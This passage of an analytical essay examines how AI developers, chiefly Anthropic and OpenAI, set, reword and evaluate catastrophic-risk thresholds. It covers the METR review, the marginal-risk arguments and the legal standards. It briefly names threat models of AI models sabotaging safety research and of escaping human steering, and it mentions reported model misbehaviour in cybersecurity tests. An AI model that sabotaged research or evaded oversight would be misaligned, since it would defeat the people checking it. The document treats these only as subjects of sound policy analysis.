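The laboratory in Jeffrey's example has no stake in the children or monkeys that might receive the vaccine, whereas an AI developer runs the tests, sets the passing threshold, and earns money if the model passes. The developer can still partly adopt Jeffrey's division of labour. He allowed that a scientist might also decide separately for each use, so the same organisation can both test the model and decide whether the evidence is enough for a given use, if it keeps the two jobs separate.

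OpenAI's framework has some of the structure needed to separate measurement from decisions about how much evidence is enough. An internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them. To separate the two more fully, the testers would give the leaders a probability and the reasons for it, and the leaders would record the threshold they used. Regulators try to make a similar division when they separate risk assessment from risk management.

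The developer would still face Douglas's problem, because its testers know what depends on their results, just as the pathologists could recognise the high-dose livers. When a tester decides whether a half-working attack program counts, they know that one answer could delay the launch. Outside graders who don't know which model they are judging could take over some of these decisions, but probably not the design of the tests.

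A division inside the company also doesn't help the people outside it. A bank deciding whether to let Astra work on its network and a government deciding whether to allow its release need different standards of evidence, as the vet and the doctor do, but "Critical" or "not Critical" reflects only OpenAI's standard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body, acknowledges that setting limits on risk involves "normative tradeoffs" and calls for discussion of them across the AI industry and beyond its developers. It leaves open how a developer should determine that a threshold has been crossed.

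The developer bears most of the loss from a false alarm, through delays and lost sales, while most of the harm from a miss would fall on strangers. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of damage, all of it to the company, and a miss does 99 units, 9 of them to the company. A company that counts only its own losses will hold a model back only if the estimated probability of danger is above 10%, where the public would want a threshold of 1%. If the estimate is 5%, the company will release the model. Publishing the estimate would be awkward, because it is rough and the company might shade it to suit its plans, but without it nobody outside can tell that the decision depended on whose losses the company counted.

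## Whether a developer's standards stay fixed as its results come in

Even a published estimate of risk helps outsiders only if the developer compares it with a fixed standard. In the earlier novice trial, novices who used the model were 2.4 times as likely to succeed, which was above the limit of 2 times. Suppose the company sees this result and raises the limit to 3 times, so that the model passes. The count of 36 novices is still right, and the model is below the new limit, but the company has set its standard based on its finding.

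A developer can also have good reasons to change a standard. Early thresholds for AI were partly guesswork, and a test result may show that one was set at the wrong level. So outsiders need to find out whether a developer changed a threshold because it had learned something about the danger or because its models were about to reach it. Anthropic is a good developer to check, because it numbers the versions of its policy, keeps the old ones online and lists the changes. It issued five versions between February and July 2026.

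### What Anthropic counts as factual

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, a risk report covers the danger from the company's models together, after taking its safeguards into account. The policy lists the core contents under two headings, "factual information" and "risk analyses". These sound like the economists' positive and normative, but they divide the contents differently:

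| Contents | Anthropic's heading | Positive or normative? |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for choosing which threats to assess | Factual information | Reporting the criteria is positive, but choosing them is normative |
| Test results and other evidence | Factual information | Positive, apart from any value judgements embedded in the tests |
| Safeguards and their effectiveness | Factual information | Positive, unless "effective" means "good enough" |
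| Risk that remains from each threat | Risk analyses | Positive if stated as a probability, disputed if stated as "low" |
| Whether a model has crossed a threshold | Risk analyses | Positive if the threshold is precise, otherwise disputed |
| Whether the benefits justify the risks | Risk analyses | Normative |

Anthropic's headings separate the evidence from the conclusions it draws. This is a sensible way to organise a document, but it is not the same as the positive-normative distinction, because conclusions can be positive too. An estimate of the probability that terrorists will use a model to make a weapon is positive, however uncertain it is, just as a forecast of next year's unemployment is. The last item, which the policy calls the risk-benefit determination, is the plainly normative one.

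The choice of threats fits its heading worst. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the new policy, says the company looks for threats that combine great potential damage with high likelihood, that AI clearly makes worse, and that still seem plausible when compared with history. The company also considers how much warning people would get. It chose four threats: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research that upsets the balance of power.

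Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of "expected damages" by multiplying the size of each harm by its probability. The multiplication is positive, but the sizes need a common unit. Suppose that each year a weapon has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten million people, and fraud is certain to cost the public $50 billion. The weapon's expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. If an analyst values a life at $10 million, that comes to $100 billion, and the weapon is the bigger threat. At $2 million a life, it comes to $20 billion, and the fraud is bigger.

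A reader can also dispute the list of main threats without disputing any of the findings. Mowshowitz thinks it odd that Anthropic's August report still leaves cyberattacks off that list, although he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own.

### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns novel chemical and biological weapons, meaning ones that nobody has made before. An ancestor of it appeared in March 2025, for models that could substantially improve the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. When Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, it gave the threshold a new wording, and it changed that wording again in May:

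| | February 2026 (version 3.0) | May 2026 (version 3.3) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" with making and using the weapon | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Who is using it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| How bad the weapon could be | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
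| Point of comparison | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Under the May wording, which version 3.4 keeps, the team must be able to use the model for the whole job, from designing the weapon to releasing it. Without the model, the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. If a model cut a team's work from three years to one but the team still needed the specialist for a single step, the model would surely have helped significantly, but it would not have replaced the specialist.

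It would be unfair to say simply that Anthropic loosened the threshold. The threshold became harder to cross in one respect but easier in another, since the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. Comparing models with a 2023 baseline also captures gradual gains that would seem small if each new model were compared only with the last, which was already so helpful.

Anthropic said it made the change to "better track the threat model of concern". Two days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 described the change as a clarification of what the earlier threshold had meant. The company believed that its past arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one. That follows where the arguments concern how much a model helps, because a model that doesn't significantly help a team can't replace the team's expert.

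The reverse matters more, because a model might cross the old threshold but not the new one, and by August that was a real possibility. In February, Anthropic had written that its models lacked the ability to "significantly help" such teams. According to The Next Web, the August report says that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. This suggests that the new wording was more than a clarification, though it doesn't prove that the models would have crossed the old threshold, which also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19.

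Mowshowitz accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about considering only that one. His larger complaint is about timing. Companies set thresholds in advance partly to stop themselves rationalising when a release is near. He now expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He doesn't want rules that nobody can relax, since developers would then never adopt strict ones, but he thinks rules should be much harder to relax than they are, especially when a decision is pending.

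Anthropic's new wording is based on the claim that scarce expertise is the main barrier to making novel weapons. That claim may still be right, and biologists can investigate it without saying how much risk they would accept. If the claim is right, the old threshold was measuring the wrong thing.

The company could make its case easier to believe by applying both thresholds for a while. When a statistics office changes its definition of unemployment, it can publish figures under both definitions for a year or two, so that nobody mistakes the effect of the new definition for a fall in unemployment. A developer could likewise report that a model crosses the February threshold but not the May one, and explain why it thinks the May one is better.

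### A pace that doubles without speeding up

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated AI research even more often. Under the February wording, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace of progress. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant the pace, which is harder to double because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

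The July version dealt with a stranger case, in which AI tools double the pace of progress but a chart shows only the usual trend. Suppose AI progress normally amounts to a ninefold gain each year, counting both extra computing power and better algorithms. Doubling that pace means fitting two years of gains into one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Now suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, since two years of threefold gains also make ninefold.

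Anthropic decided that this case does not cross the threshold. It argues that if AI's help only makes up for a slowdown, the trend may well continue instead of accelerating, and it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. That is a positive argument about means, and it may be a good one. But someone who fears that AI systems will sabotage the research they carry out might want an alarm when AI is doing half the work, whether or not the trend accelerates. Anthropic admits in the policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

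### Scores on either side of a line

A developer can also keep the wording of a threshold but change how much weight it gives the tests. For the February report, Anthropic used a set of automated research tasks to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 could match an entry-level researcher. The designer of the tasks had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule this out, and the model scored 0.613. Anthropic nevertheless concluded from other evidence that the model had not reached that level.

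That conclusion is consistent with the rule, because a test that no longer rules something out hasn't shown it to be true. But it means the score could only be used to support a claim of safety. Anthropic could have cited a score of 0.59 as evidence that the model was safe, and when the model scored 0.613, the company turned to other evidence.

Anthropic has also set aside a numerical threshold to be more cautious. In a trial with Claude Opus 4, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet (63% against 25%), which was below the company's threshold of 2.8 times for stronger safeguards. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them.

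Both decisions may have been wise, but they show that the real standard was the judgement of Anthropic's staff, who used the numbers as guides. Outsiders can't check whether that kind of judgement has stayed the same from one model to the next.

### Sixteen colleagues and a missing answer

Anthropic's main evidence about Opus 4.6 as a researcher was a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model, with better tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the February report, none of them believed the model met the threshold.

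METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report, with access to some unpublished material, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Five of the sixteen respondents had at first given answers that implied a more capable model. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had lowered their opinion of the model on reflection. Four then agreed that the model fell short. The fifth never answered the question directly, though Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

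Changing sixteen noes to fifteen and a blank hardly affects the evidence, and METR's other objections were more serious. The survey's lowest option was a chance of less than 50%. Its results would have been the same whether all fifteen put the chance at 1% or at 40%, which nobody would call "very low". METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%.

The survey's wording may also have influenced people's answers. Its title and introduction made clear that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level, and one table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". The company followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk, which could have made them feel pressure to back down. METR found no reason to think that the pressure had been strong, but it had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

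METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. Progress could still accelerate dangerously if AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose only the direction.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a whole field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

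This review seems to support the separatists. METR rejected the reasoning but accepted the conclusion, and it could do both without saying how much risk it would tolerate. Someone who wants all AI development to stop could recount the survey and also get fifteen. But neither organisation defined "very low", so they may have agreed on the words while having different probabilities in mind.

METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) takes into account the corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. It drops the objections to the miscount and to Anthropic's omission of the word "modest" when describing the tool improvements that the survey asked people to imagine. It keeps the objections to the answer scale, the wording, the small sample and the gap in the argument. The expected corrections would therefore make the description of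 the survey more accurate, but would not make the survey stronger evidence.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's ratings have also changed. In February, the company rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In a later update, it kept the rating at very low but said the risk was higher than before. In August, it raised its rating for misalignment to "low".

The Next Web reports that Anthropic cited recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests. Yet Anthropic wrote that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty, although its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low.

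Greater uncertainty can raise a developer's estimate of risk without any change in its values. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% if Anthropic's safety argument is sound and 5% if it has a serious flaw. If the company is 98% sure that the argument is sound, its overall estimate should be about 0.2%. If a few embarrassing incidents reduce its confidence to 80%, the estimate rises to about 1.1%, even though the argument itself hasn't changed.

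Alternatively, Anthropic's estimate may have barely changed, and the company may have chosen the higher word because it considers understating a risk worse than overstating it. That would be a value judgement of the kind Rudner described. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because Anthropic hasn't said what probabilities "very low" and "low" stand for. Mowshowitz, who leans towards "medium", thinks that without strict definitions any such verdict will rest partly on a general impression.

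Anthropic had a Claude model review the draft report with access to internal discussions, and the model wrote that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company". Some senior staff may have disagreed about the danger, and others only about which word to use for it. They may not have known which kind of disagreement they were having, but they could have found out with a published scale.

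Another revision in the same report is much easier to interpret, because Anthropic corrected its estimate after finding a fact it had missed and did not have to change its standard. It discovered that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had not been running for about 50,000 people who rated and tested its models, mostly through outside vendors. These people had exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic had overlooked them in its February report, so it now rates the weapons risk at that time as "low" instead of "very low". It searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

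### Counting only the added risk

Anthropic made its largest change of standard when it rewrote its policy in February. The earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company, whatever other companies did, not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". The new policy contains plans for Anthropic and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot promise to follow alone.

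Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world might then be less safe.

This reasoning allows arguments about marginal risk, the risk that one company adds to what other companies' models would cause anyway. Anthropic uses "absolute risk" to mean the industry's total risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

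The marginal risk from each company's model can be far lower than the risk from all the models together. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and a terrorist needs only one of them to carry out an attack. If any one company withdraws its model, the terrorist can use another, so each company's marginal risk is zero. But if all five withdrew their models, the attack would be impossible. Each company could accurately report that it adds no risk, and none of the five reports would include the danger that the models create together.

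Economists usually advise people to think at the margin. A bakery deciding whether to open for an extra hour should compare the extra sales with the extra costs, and ignore the rent it has to pay regardless. This advice can fail when many small harms add up. Each driver in a city adds almost nothing to the smog, so no driver has much reason to stay at home, and everyone breathes bad air. Economists usually recommend a rule or a tax for all drivers, and Anthropic hopes governments will provide something similar for AI.

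Estimating marginal or absolute risk is a positive question. Choosing which one must stay below the limit is normative, because it depends on whether a company is responsible only for the difference it makes or also for taking part in something dangerous. A marginal standard can become more lenient even if nobody changes the policy. If a rival releases a dangerous model overnight, the risk that a careful company adds may fall from one in 500 to one in 5,000. A model that failed a limit of one in 1,000 on Monday would then pass on Tuesday with the same test results.

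Anthropic has put some limits on the argument. If it judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must explain how it compares with competitors and what it has done to warn the public. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

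A proper estimate of marginal risk would also include the company's effect on its rivals. Anthropic concedes in its February report that it may speed them up, since they can copy its models' abilities and its commercial success attracts investment to the industry. The company says it isn't obvious whether faster development raises or lowers the overall risk, and calls these effects a meaningful caveat to its low ratings. The effects could make Anthropic's marginal risk larger than the risk from its own models alone.

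The same report concludes that Anthropic's work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because staying at the frontier lets the company do good. Its examples include discounts for charities, published safety research and advice to policymakers. It gives no figures for these benefits, no weights for comparing them with a small chance of disaster, and no limit on the risk they could justify. That may not matter much while the risks are low. But Anthropic expects its argument to depend more on the benefits if the risks rise, so the standard is vaguest when people would most need it. The company adds that it doesn't think its position is worth preserving no matter what.

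### Who can move the line

Other developers let their standards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must publicly announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its own use of the safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The required announcement makes OpenAI's condition easier to check than Google DeepMind's.

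Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons, the AI of 2023, is more advanced than OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's. The more advanced the baseline, the less a given model appears to add, so two companies could run the same trial and only one of them report significant help.

Outside reviewers can catch mistakes like the miscounted survey answer, and they could apply a company's old threshold to its new results. At present, companies largely decide when such reviews happen. METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company veto publication of METR's review. Anthropic neither vetoed the review nor removed anything from it, and METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive details.

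Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain an outside review only when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions for themselves. So when Anthropic rewords that threshold, it also changes when it must obtain a review. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review at any time, but it did not request one for the August report.

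The policy also provides for a third party to check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures. For the novel-weapons threshold, the third party could confirm that the board approved the new wording and that the company published it on time. Its remit would not include judging whether "functionally substitute" set the threshold in the right place.

A legal standard would take some of these decisions away from the company. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, for harms such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. California's Senate Bill 53 sets numerical thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An attack with a novel pathogen that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under the law but would fall far below the COVID-19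 scale in Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic can't change the law's figures after a worrying test. The law also requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks, although it lets them set their own capability thresholds.

Legislators can also set a threshold in the wrong place, and they are slower to correct it. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legal duties for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may eventually need less computing power, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make more sense. Legislators who adopted such a threshold would have to define for themselves how much help is too much. They might well define it badly, but a developer could not reword it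 just before releasing its next model.
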